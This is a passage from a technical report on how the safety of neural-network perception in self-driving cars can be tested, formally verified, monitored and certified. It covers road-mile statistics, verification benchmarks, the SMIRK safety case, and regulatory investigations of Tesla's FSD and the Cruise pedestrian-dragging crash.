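Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years for this. A single death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Injury rates take fewer miles to test because injuries are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, just under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

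Kalra and Paddock assume that nothing is known about the car's safety before its first mile. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) object that developers already have evidence from design and earlier tests, and they combine it with the evidence from road miles. As a simplified example, suppose the true rate is either 0.1 or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the earlier evidence gives the lower rate a probability of 90 per cent. About 75 million miles without a death then raise that probability to 95 per cent. If the earlier evidence justifies only 50 per cent, reaching 95 per cent takes nearly 300 million miles without a death.

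The 90 per cent is hard to justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that machine learning rules out most of the established ways to gain such confidence, which makes evidence from the road more important. One of the researchers behind this approach wrote in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that strong claims remain hard to prove.

Retraining makes the problem worse because the formula assumes one fixed $p$. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires that the miles come from the same version of the software. Suppose the old version drove 200 million miles without a death and the retrained one has driven 75 million. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with equal test scores can behave differently in unusual conditions, so the manufacturer can't simply add the two figures. The 75 million miles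 alone support only an upper limit of 4.0 deaths per 100 million miles. The older miles still count as earlier evidence, but only to the extent that someone can argue that retraining changed little. To complete the full test with 100 cars, the manufacturer would have to leave the software unchanged for more than twelve years.

### Testing one condition at a time

Missed pedestrians are much more common than deaths, so an inspector can count them in a reasonable time. By the same formula, if a detector finds all 299 pedestrians in a test, we can be 95 per cent confident that it misses at most 1 per cent. The 299 must be different people, because twenty frames of the same person are closer to one test than to twenty.

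Inspectors split the results by condition because a single figure for all pedestrians can hide a high miss rate for children at night, but the number of people needed for the test then grows quickly. Four kinds of weather, three levels of light, three distances, three degrees of occlusion and two age groups make 216 combinations, which would need about 65,000 different people. Some combinations, such as half-hidden children in snow at night, are hard to film at all. If the detector missed slightly more than 1 per cent of pedestrians in every combination, it would still pass about ten of them by luck.

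*Hermes' Seal* (2026) proposes a pass rule that sets minimum precision and recall for each image. The rule also requires the detector to find every object marked as safety-critical, such as a pedestrian or a red light, so it can't make up for missing a child by finding ten parked cars. But somebody still has to choose the images, and a list of conditions written before the Tempe crash might well have left out a woman pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk.

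Altered images can fill some of the gaps in the test data. If a program adds fog to a labelled photograph, the pedestrians stay where they were, so the old labels still apply. Other methods don't need labels. *DeepXplore* (2017) runs several networks on the same image and searches for small changes that make their outputs differ, since at least one network must then be wrong. This can't reveal a mistake that all the networks share, and networks trained on similar images may share mistakes.

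In a simulator, an inspector can have a child run out from behind a van a thousand times, at a slightly different speed each time. But the results depend on how realistic the images are. In the experiments with stitched networks, a perception network trained on real streets led to poor driving in a simulator, even with a retrained planner. A network may fail or succeed in a simulator because the images are artificial. Repeating a sample of the simulated scenes with dummies on a test track would show how far to trust the other simulated results.

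### Neuron coverage

Software engineers often check whether their tests have run every line of a program. This check is almost useless for a neural network, because processing a single image runs nearly all the code. *DeepXplore* proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, the share of neurons that at least one test image activates above a set threshold. In its experiments, 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits activated between 57.7 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons in three networks, which seemed to show that ordinary tests leave parts of a network unexamined.

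Others found the measure too easy to satisfy. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached almost 100 per cent on it, and reports that undiscovered faults remained. The networks and thresholds presumably differed, but a measure that depends so much on them is hard to use as a standard.

Neurons work in combination, so a test can activate every neuron and still miss most patterns of activity. If one image activates neurons 1 and 2 of a four-neuron layer and another activates neurons 3 and 4, coverage is 100 per cent, but the images have produced only two of the 16 possible on-off patterns. A layer with 64 neurons has about 18 billion billion possible patterns.

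In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage helps to find faults. They took programs that search for images a network gets wrong and added a reward for activating more neurons. The resulting test sets had higher coverage but revealed fewer faults. The images also looked less natural, and the networks' answers were concentrated on fewer classes. A supplier's claim of 100 per cent neuron coverage is therefore no evidence that a detector is safe, although a very low figure may indicate that the test images are too similar.

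### Bounding all outputs at once

A test covers only the images it includes. Formal verification proves mathematically that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set. The set usually contains all images that differ from one photograph by at most a small amount $\epsilon$ at each pixel. If each pixel in a frame from Bertha can stay the same or become one grey level lighter or darker, the number of possible images has about 215,000 digits, so nobody can test them one by one.

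The simplest proof method calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Here is a network with two inputs and two neurons, where ReLU is the rule that replaces negative values with zero:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2).$$

The inputs could be two pixels with brightness 0.5 and 0.2, each of which may change by up to 0.1, so $x_1$ lies in [0.4, 0.6] and $x_2$ in [0.1, 0.3]. The first neuron's output is lowest when $x_1$ is smallest and $x_2$ is largest, at 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and highest in the opposite case, at 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. The second neuron's output lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Both are always positive, so ReLU changes nothing. This proves that $y$, the first output minus the second, is at least 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 and at most 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6.

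With both neurons positive, the formula simplifies to $y = x_1 - 2x_2$, so the true range is only −0.2 to 0.4. The calculated range is wider because the method treats the neurons separately. The first neuron reaches 1.1 only when $x_1$ is 0.6, but the second is 0.5 only when $x_1$ is 0.4.

Suppose the network loses the pedestrian if $y$ exceeds 0.5. In fact $y$ can't exceed 0.5, but the range doesn't prove this because it extends to 0.6. The overestimate also grows from layer to layer. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) notes that in deep networks such bounds often become too wide to be useful.

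### Splitting the problem into cases

One remedy is to divide the input range. For $x_1$ in [0.4, 0.5], the same calculation gives a range of [−0.3, 0.4] for $y$, and for $x_1$ in [0.5, 0.6] it gives [−0.2, 0.5]. Together, these results prove that $y$ does not exceed 0.5 anywhere in the input range, which the calculation on the undivided range could not prove.

Another remedy is to keep formulas instead of ranges for as long as possible, as in the simplification to $x_1 - 2x_2$. This is harder when a neuron's input can be positive or negative. If the input $z$ lies in [−1, 3], ReLU is a bent line, and the verifier encloses it between two straight ones. The upper line is $0.75(z + 1)$ and the lower one is $\alpha z$. The verifier chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 to get the tightest result.

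The leading verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, combines these ideas. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), it computes a straight-line bound and checks whether the bound's worst value is acceptable. If not, it splits the set and repeats the check, handling tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. For images, which have too many inputs to divide, it can split on the neurons instead, treating positive and negative as separate cases.

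Reluplex, an exact method that Guy Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, relies on a network becoming a linear formula once every ReLU is fixed as on or off. It searches these on/off cases for one that breaks the property, and considers a neuron's two states separately only when it has to. Given enough time, it finds either a proof or a counterexample. But 300 neurons have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible on/off patterns, and in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) always got a definite answer with Marabou, Reluplex's successor, but on networks with a single layer of ten neurons.

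### What verifiers can do in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that alpha-beta-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. Vibecheck, which two developers created in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

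Progress on small networks has been considerable. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, took the original researchers from seconds to days per problem, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three verifiers solved all 186 problems with less than two minutes for each. These are alpha-beta-CROWN's results on ACAS Xu and on several vision tasks:

| Task | Network | Permitted change | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
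|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | ranges of flight states | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million weights | from one pixel to all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Indoor objects | 0.5 to 7.4 million weights | tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Reduced YOLOv2 | images of 52 × 52 pixels | small change to any pixel | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 weights | 1/255 at every pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
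| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million weights | 1 to 15 units at every pixel | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Network size is not the only obstacle to verification. VGG-16 is large, but some of its verification problems allow only one pixel to change. The camera movements allowed in the indoor-object task are also tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. The two better traffic-sign networks recognised more than 95 per cent of German signs in ordinary tests, but no verifier could prove any property of them.

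The detector comes closest to this report's subject, but it is a much simplified YOLO with a far smaller backbone, and a frame from Bertha has 167 times as many pixels as its input. The property requires that the network still detect the object with sufficient confidence in at least one of its 845 boxes. It applies to the raw output, before non-maximum suppression, which might then delete that box.

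Designers can make networks easier to verify by training them for it, though this somewhat reduces their accuracy. One of the competition's networks classifies 83.5 per cent of small photographs correctly, and alpha-beta-CROWN could prove that its classifications of 66.0 per cent were both correct and stable under changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. For changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures for a network of the same design were only 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

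Verifiers can be wrong. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any other. Nobody found a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had already removed most pictures with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose faulty verifiers. Rounding is another problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues hope to require proofs that a separate program can check. An inspector should also ask which file the proof covers, because a proof about the original network does not protect against errors introduced by converting it. Converting D-FINE to 16-bit numbers once reduced its score almost to zero.

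Retraining a network invalidates any proof about it and weakens the evidence from test miles. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small digit classifiers that differed only in the random seed. The classifiers' accuracy was almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN could prove stability for an average of 54.3 per cent of 100 test pictures, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Part of this variation may reflect how hard each network was to verify within five minutes, not how stable it was. Either way, the result for one training run does not reliably predict the result for the next.

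### Proofs about boxes

A detector should keep reporting the object and keep its box in roughly the right place. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) therefore prove limits on the IoU between the predicted box and the correct one. They apply this to a network that finds a runway for an approaching aircraft. An existing verifier first calculates how far each edge of the box can move. Their own method then finds the lowest IoU those movements allow.

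The second step can be loose in the same way as the two-neuron example. Suppose the correct box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the verifier has shown that each side edge can move inwards by up to 10 pixels while the top and bottom stay in place. At worst the box is 80 pixels wide and the IoU is 0.80. Plain interval arithmetic gives a range of 16,000 to 20,000 square pixels for both the overlap and the predicted box. It then combines the smallest overlap with the largest predicted box to get 16,000 / (20,000 + 20,000 − 16,000) = 0.67, although no single box has both values. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by showing that the IoU always falls as an edge moves away from its correct position. The worst case therefore has each edge at one end of its range, so the program needs to check only those combinations.

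The table shows the share of runway boxes for which they could prove an IoU of at least 0.5:

| Permitted change | Plain intervals for the IoU | Exact limits for the IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Noise up to 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise up to 0.0008 | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness up to 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness up to 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |

The improvement is large, but the permitted changes are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, noise of 0.0004 is about a tenth of one grey level. The permitted brightness changes are larger because all pixels change together. The network has three convolutional layers and always outputs one box. The tests used 40 synthetic images of 256 × 256 pixels, all showing one airport in clear weather.

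Full-size detectors are harder to verify. They output a varying number of boxes, and *LipSSD* (2026) lists confidence thresholds and non-maximum suppression among the further complications. *ROSAR* (2024) called the verification of detectors such as YOLOX infeasible in most cases. Median smoothing works for larger networks. It runs the detector on many noisy copies of an image and takes the median of the results. This allows a guarantee for both positions and classes, but the repeated runs take too long for many uses. Other methods guarantee a result only with a stated probability. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) applies this approach to segmentation networks.

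### No formula for a pedestrian

Even with faster verifiers, the image proofs above would cover only close neighbours of a particular picture with a known answer. A carmaker would like to prove that the network draws a box around the pedestrian in every image that contains one. That would require a complete definition of which grids of brightness values contain a pedestrian, and nobody can write one. Such a definition would itself be a perfect detector that the car could use instead of the network.

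ACAS Xu avoids the problem because its five inputs are quantities such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. Engineers can write a rule for a whole region of the sky, such as one covering all aircraft that are far away and much slower. No such rule exists for pixels. Even a camera movement that shifts the picture by one pixel produces an image outside most of the sets in the proofs. In the patch of grey values used earlier to explain convolution, such a shift changes some pixels from 10 to 90, while the proofs typically allow changes of one or two levels.

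One way around this is to let a second network define the images. In the cGAN benchmark, an image generator produces a picture from five numbers. One is the distance to a vehicle ahead, and the other four vary the surroundings. The verifier treats the generator and the distance-estimating network as a single network, and checks whether the estimate stays close to the distance entered. Alpha-beta-CROWN found 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples in 21 problems. These proofs are an advance because they cover changes that people can describe, but they apply only to pictures that the generator can produce, and the generator learned from a training set of its own.

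Cohen and colleagues, whose runway detector became unstable at longer distances, raise the related question of how far away it has to be stable and with what IoU. Aviation engineers have to set these requirements, and a verifier cannot determine them. Cohen and colleagues suggest either retraining the detector or adding a safety net that operates during flight.

### Monitors that flag unfamiliar images

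A runtime monitor runs alongside the network and raises an alarm when an image, or part of one, seems too different from the training set. The simplest monitor raises the alarm when the network's highest class probability is low. This often fails because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the raw class scores. Suppose a network gives a car the scores 4, 1 and 0 for "car", "person" and "road". The probability of "car" is then 0.94. A mattress might get the scores 1, −2 and −3, which also give "car" a probability of 0.94. A monitor that uses the highest raw score would distinguish the car, with a score of 4, from the mattress, with a score of 1. Other monitors compare the network's inner values with their averages over the training set. If a value averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a reading of 15 is 2.5 standard deviations from the average.

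Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tested the first two methods on segmentation in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. They set each alarm threshold to catch 95 per cent of the pixels on unfamiliar objects, then counted false alarms. On simulated streets with unusual objects, the highest-probability method wrongly flagged about 34 per cent of ordinary pixels and the highest-raw-score method about 27 per cent. On real streets, where the unfamiliar objects were classes left out of training, such as motorcycles, the figures were about 25 and 14 per cent. In a frame from Bertha, 14 per cent is about 63,000 pixels.

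Detectors have similar trouble. In *VOS* (2022), Du and colleagues trained a detector on the BDD100K driving images and set the monitor's threshold to accept 95 per cent of familiar objects. When the monitor used the highest probability as its score, it also accepted about 81 per cent of unfamiliar objects from COCO photographs. Their method, which creates artificial outliers among the network's internal values and trains the detector to separate them from real objects, reduced this figure to about 44 per cent.

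A monitor with a stricter threshold catches more problems but raises more false alarms. At 25 frames a second, a monitor that wrongly flags 1 per cent of frames raises a false alarm every four seconds on average, which is too often for a car to brake each time.

Monitors also depend on data. Engineers choose the threshold using recordings they already have, so a new city or camera may set off constant alarms. They measure the detection rate on unfamiliar objects that somebody thought to collect, and a monitor that recognises a sofa on the road may still miss a fallen traffic light. Many monitors also use the same feature maps as the network they supervise. Monodepth's depth map showed empty road where the refrigerator stood. If its feature maps also contained no trace of the refrigerator, a monitor using them would have raised no alarm.

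A familiar image does not guarantee a correct output either. The detector can miss a child at dusk even when the training set contains many such scenes and the monitor therefore gives the image an ordinary score.

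## Certification and crash investigation

Someone must decide whether the test results, proofs and monitors are enough evidence that a car is safe before it goes on sale, and find out what failed after a crash. Engineers used to do both jobs by tracing each written requirement to the code that fulfils it, but they cannot trace requirements this way through a trained network. Newer rules therefore require evidence about the training data and the behaviour of the finished system, while crash investigators depend mostly on what the car recorded and what its maker is willing to release.

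### The paper trail

ISO 26262, the main international safety standard for electronics and software in cars, first appeared in 2011. It covers harm from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. Developers begin with a possible hazard and rate how badly it could hurt people, how often cars are in situations where it could do so, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. These ratings determine how strict the rest of the work must be. Developers then divide the safety goal into requirements for the system, the software and each small unit of code. They record every link, so an assessor can trace any requirement to its code and tests, or any line of code back to the requirement behind it.

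Much of Bertha's software would have suited this method. For example, an assessor could have read the rule that excluded parts of the image where no pedestrian could stand, and then required a test on a steep hill.

Now suppose the requirement is that the car must brake for any pedestrian in its path, and the detector is a trained network. The trail breaks at several points:

1. Engineers have to specify what a pedestrian is. A collection of labelled images takes the place of a written definition.
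2. They design the software. In a hand-written chain, each module has a task that comes from the requirements. A network's layers have sizes and connections, but no layer has the job of finding legs or half-hidden people.
3. They write the code. It consists of general operations such as convolution and would be the same for a detector of traffic cones. Only the weights make it a pedestrian detector, and no requirement leads to any particular weight.
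4. They review and test each unit. A reviewer can confirm that the code multiplies correctly, but that reveals nothing about missed pedestrians, and neither does the share of lines that the tests have run.
5. They correct a fault. In written code, the trail shows which other parts a change affects and which tests to repeat. Retraining can change every weight, so the team has to repeat all of them.

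Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, adds that engineers have little field experience with such networks, which also make new kinds of errors. Schwalbe tried to restore some traceability by checking a detector's internal values against written rules, such as the rule that eyes usually belong to an obstacle. A pedestrian detector has no output for "eye", so Schwalbe attached a small linear model to one of the network's layers and trained it on a few labelled examples to mark such parts. A program can then check whether the detector reports an obstacle wherever the small model finds an eye.

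Both outputs are matters of degree, so the check uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. In one common version, the truth value of "if A, then B" is

$$\min(1,\; 1 - a + b),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the truth values of A and B. If the small model gives "eye" a value of 0.9 and the detector gives "pedestrian" only 0.2, the rule has a value of 0.3, and the program flags the image. Schwalbe reports that such checks uncovered a substantial share of errors while the detector was running. But somebody has to think of each rule, and if the layer contains no trace of a person, the small model will not find an eye there either.

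### What newer standards require

If a detector misses a child at dusk while the camera works and the code runs as written, ISO 26262 does not count the miss as a malfunction. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such failures under the name "safety of the intended functionality". A gap in the training set can cause one. Under this standard, developers list the situations they know could trigger dangerous behaviour, test the system in them, and change the design until they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They then search for dangerous situations nobody had listed and estimate how likely it is that others remain.

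*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) points out that the standard sets high-level requirements for the evidence, but each developer has to work out how to collect it and argue that it is enough. The standard does not set a minimum number of training images or specify a method for explaining a network's output.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, a preliminary form of standard. It defines a separate life cycle for the dataset, in which developers write safety requirements for the data, then design, collect, check and maintain the dataset to meet them. Explainability is one of several properties that can support the safety argument, and developers have to decide how much of it their system needs.

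Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning, whose second issue dates from 2024, applicants have to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the data are complete and representative for those conditions. They also have to keep training and test data separate. The guidance distinguishes the explanations that engineers and investigators need from those a pilot needs during a flight. It covers systems that assist or cooperate with people, but not ones that fly without them.

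All three documents trace a requirement to a list of what the images must contain, then to the images themselves, and finally to test results, without tracing it through the network's weights. An assessor can check each of these steps, but whether the check reveals the faults that matter depends on how well the developers choose the list and the tests.

### The UN rules of June 2026

Industry standards bind manufacturers only where a law, a contract or an authority requires them, whereas vehicle regulations can be binding in themselves. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

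The forum adopted a UN Regulation for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and a Global Technical Regulation that also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States. China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan developed the Global Technical Regulation together, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

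GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary by a service that tracks vehicle rules, lists four main duties for manufacturers under the Global Technical Regulation: run a safety management system; test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads; present a complete safety case; and monitor and report on their vehicles after sale. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the January 2026 draft required systems to pose no unreasonable risk and to at least match a competent and careful human driver. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs.

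Siddartha Khastgir, a specialist in safe autonomy, calls the UN approach technology neutral in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). Under such rules, a hand-written chain and a network trained end to end must meet the same performance requirements. Evidence about training images, or about why a network behaves as it does, would then mostly belong in the manufacturer's safety case. The amount of this evidence that an authority demands may depend on the official guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that UN working groups were still revising that guidance in September 2026. China is also preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements.

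Because manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, the regulator mostly examines the evidence after the vehicles are on the road. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, including how far Tesla relied on treating some safety standards as inapplicable to the car.

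### SMIRK, a safety case anyone can check

Manufacturers rarely publish their safety cases. Borg and colleagues published one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and exists only in a driving simulator. They believe it is the first completely open safety case for a learned component of a driver-assistance system. They released the code, images and safety argument together, so outsiders can trace the safety case from start to finish.

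If SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car will reach in less than four seconds, a small YOLOv5 detector searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, an autoencoder, checks whether that part of the image looks familiar. It compresses that part to 1,024 numbers and tries to rebuild it from them. The autoencoder has learned to do this only for images like those in the training set, so if the error is large, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake. Otherwise, a few written rules check that the result is physically plausible before the car brakes with full force.

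The top claim is that the detector meets its safety requirements under narrow conditions. The car drives at up to 70 kilometres per hour on a single-lane country road in clear daylight. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line. To support the claim, the team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that prescribes 34 documents and other pieces of evidence.

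The main requirement is that SMIRK brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team identified two hazards. SMIRK may miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake, or it may brake for no reason, which the driver has no chance to prevent. The numerical limits fit this assessment, allowing the detector to miss 7 per cent of nearby pedestrians but raise only one false alarm per 1,000 images.

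Twenty data requirements follow from these limits. The images must show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, from every angle, at every speed up to a run, and of every type that occurs in the stated conditions. No label box may be more than 10 per cent larger than necessary in either direction. A table links the data requirements to the safety requirements they support, much as ISO 26262 links requirements to code.

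The simulator supplied eight human figures, and the team recorded each on 616 different walks. They trained the detector on only three of them, two men and a woman in casual or office clothes. For the final tests they kept back a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male road worker. Engineers from a company that had not helped to develop the detector ran those tests, on 208,884 images. The results were:

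| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the check for unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone raised too many false alarms, many of them for pyramids and other simple shapes that represented harmless objects. With the autoencoder, SMIRK rejected all these shapes and passed. Borg and colleagues conclude that it met every requirement.

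In the detailed results, the autoencoder reduced false alarms within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but it also rejected 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians, all within 50 metres. The road worker accounts for 2,546 of these. Each figure appears in about 29,000 images at that range, so SMIRK missed the worker in nearly 9 per cent of them. That is above the 7 per cent limit, but this is not apparent from the average over all three figures. Borg and colleagues separately checked one group, the children, whom they considered the most difficult, and found a miss rate of 0.81 per cent.

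The likely reason is that the three figures in the training set wore casual or office clothes. The autoencoder worked as designed and rejected something unlike the training images. The data requirements did not prevent this because they required every type of pedestrian to appear somewhere in the data, but not necessarily in the part used for training. SMIRK never reconsiders a rejected object, which could make the fault worse, since a wrong rejection in a single frame would then prevent braking altogether.

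Tests of the whole system did not reveal the problem. Four scenarios included the road worker, and the team ran each twice, varying the speeds and distances slightly. SMIRK braked in all eight runs. If each run had an independent 9 per cent chance of failure, all eight would still succeed 47 per cent of the time.

The written requirement for SMIRK allows no more than 1 per cent of five-frame sequences to have more than one miss, but the results table uses a limit of 3 per cent. SMIRK's rate of 2.3 per cent meets the limit in the table but not the written requirement.

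The other gap is in the choice of scenarios. Combining all the figures, directions, speeds and distances would give 2,430 tests. The team reduced these to 25, which it describes as covering every pair of values, such as "child" with "moving diagonally away". But six figures and five directions alone make 30 pairs, too many for 25 tests to cover. In the only test with a pedestrian coming straight towards the car, a woman ran from 20 metres away and the car hit her at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. In the only other collision, the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second. Both tests still count as passed because SMIRK had started to brake at the first opportunity.

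Borg and colleagues acknowledge the larger limitations. The simulated road contained only what they put there, so the detector was tested on far fewer confusing objects than it would encounter on a real road. All the pedestrians also had the same radar signature. They did not require the detector to explain its outputs, and the safety case is complete without any account of what the weights represent. An explanation of the detector would not have revealed the wrong limit or the missing pairs, which an outsider can find because the documents are public.

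### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Most carmakers' evidence becomes visible, if at all, when a regulator demands it after crashes. In October 2024 NHTSA began to investigate Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road. Tesla had begun removing radar from its system in mid-2021 and relied on cameras alone. The investigation, PE24031, concerned a function that Tesla introduced, which is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust degrades the camera images and then warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed the investigation's first stage on 18 March 2026.

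The agency counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before the impact. Such a warning comes too late to be useful, because a driver travelling at 30 metres per second needs at least 3.6 seconds' warning to stop before a stationary car. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking, then needs about another 64 metres to stop at a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared.

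Tesla's responses to NHTSA included further crashes in similar conditions, again with a late warning or none. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying and analysing such crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period. The count of nine is therefore uncertain, and would be even if the network were fully understood.

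Tesla began developing an update to the warning function on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash of November 2023 to the agency. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The agency did not know when the update had reached customers or which cars had it. In April 2025, Tesla said publicly that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation caused by glare.

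NHTSA opened a more thorough engineering analysis, EA26002, on the day it closed the first stage. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and six more incidents that may be related. In the opening document, NHTSA raises concerns about the warning function both in its original form and after the update.

The agency's next letter shows what an investigator wants to see when the weights cannot be read. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, contains 24 numbered requests. For two versions of the warning function, called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, Tesla had to provide:

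- the sizes of the training, validation and test sets, and the number of examples with fog, glare or airborne dust;
- the counts of correct warnings, false warnings, missed cases and correct silences;
- the threshold for a warning, with the dates of any changes and the reasons for them;
- ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers the function.

The letter also required Tesla to state how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how much time passes between the first sign of poor visibility and the warning. For each crash, the agency asked for logs, videos with and without the system's annotations, and a rendering of the path the system had planned. The requests concern the data, the errors and the record of each run, which an outsider can interpret, and none is for the network's weights.

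Several of NHTSA's requests concern Tesla's decisions. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asked for the reasons and any safety studies. It also asked which changes had reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they had increased the number of missed cases. Finally, it requested everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

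The inquiry also covers Tesla's public claims. The letter lists 15 examples of how the company and Elon Musk describe FSD, including Musk's statement that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla must say whether each is accurate. In its defence, Tesla can cite a footnote on its website saying that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. The reply was due on 12 August 2026, and the agency had warned that it could fine Tesla up to about 139 million dollars if the company did not respond fully.

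If Tesla's figures showed few training examples with dust, that would suggest, but not prove, why warnings were missed in dust. A warning function can also fail because its threshold is too high or because the camera captures too little detail. To tell these causes apart, engineers would have to replay the recorded images with different thresholds and retrain the function with more examples.

### What the logs showed in the Cruise crash

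On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her before stopping. It then pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 6 metres. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the events from the car's logs and videos for a review commissioned by Cruise and published in January 2024.

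According to Exponent, the software detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. It was programmed to clear the lane after such an impact, so the car set off again and reached 7.7 miles per hour. A wide-angle camera on the left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them, so the car kept moving.

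As with the Tempe crash, separate records of detection, classification and planned movement let investigators find the steps at which the system went wrong. They also allowed Cruise to recall the software in 950 cars and change what a car does after such a collision, even though no one had yet explained the detector's failure. Investigators cannot tell from the logs why the network failed to classify the legs. Training sets probably contain few pictures of a person under the car carrying the camera, but confirming that as the cause would take further tests.

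The dragging was visible on video, but Cruise left it out of its first report to NHTSA. In 2024 the company admitted that it had submitted a false report. No method for interpreting networks would have helped the agency in this case, because people at Cruise already knew the fact that the report omitted.

### Secrecy and opacity

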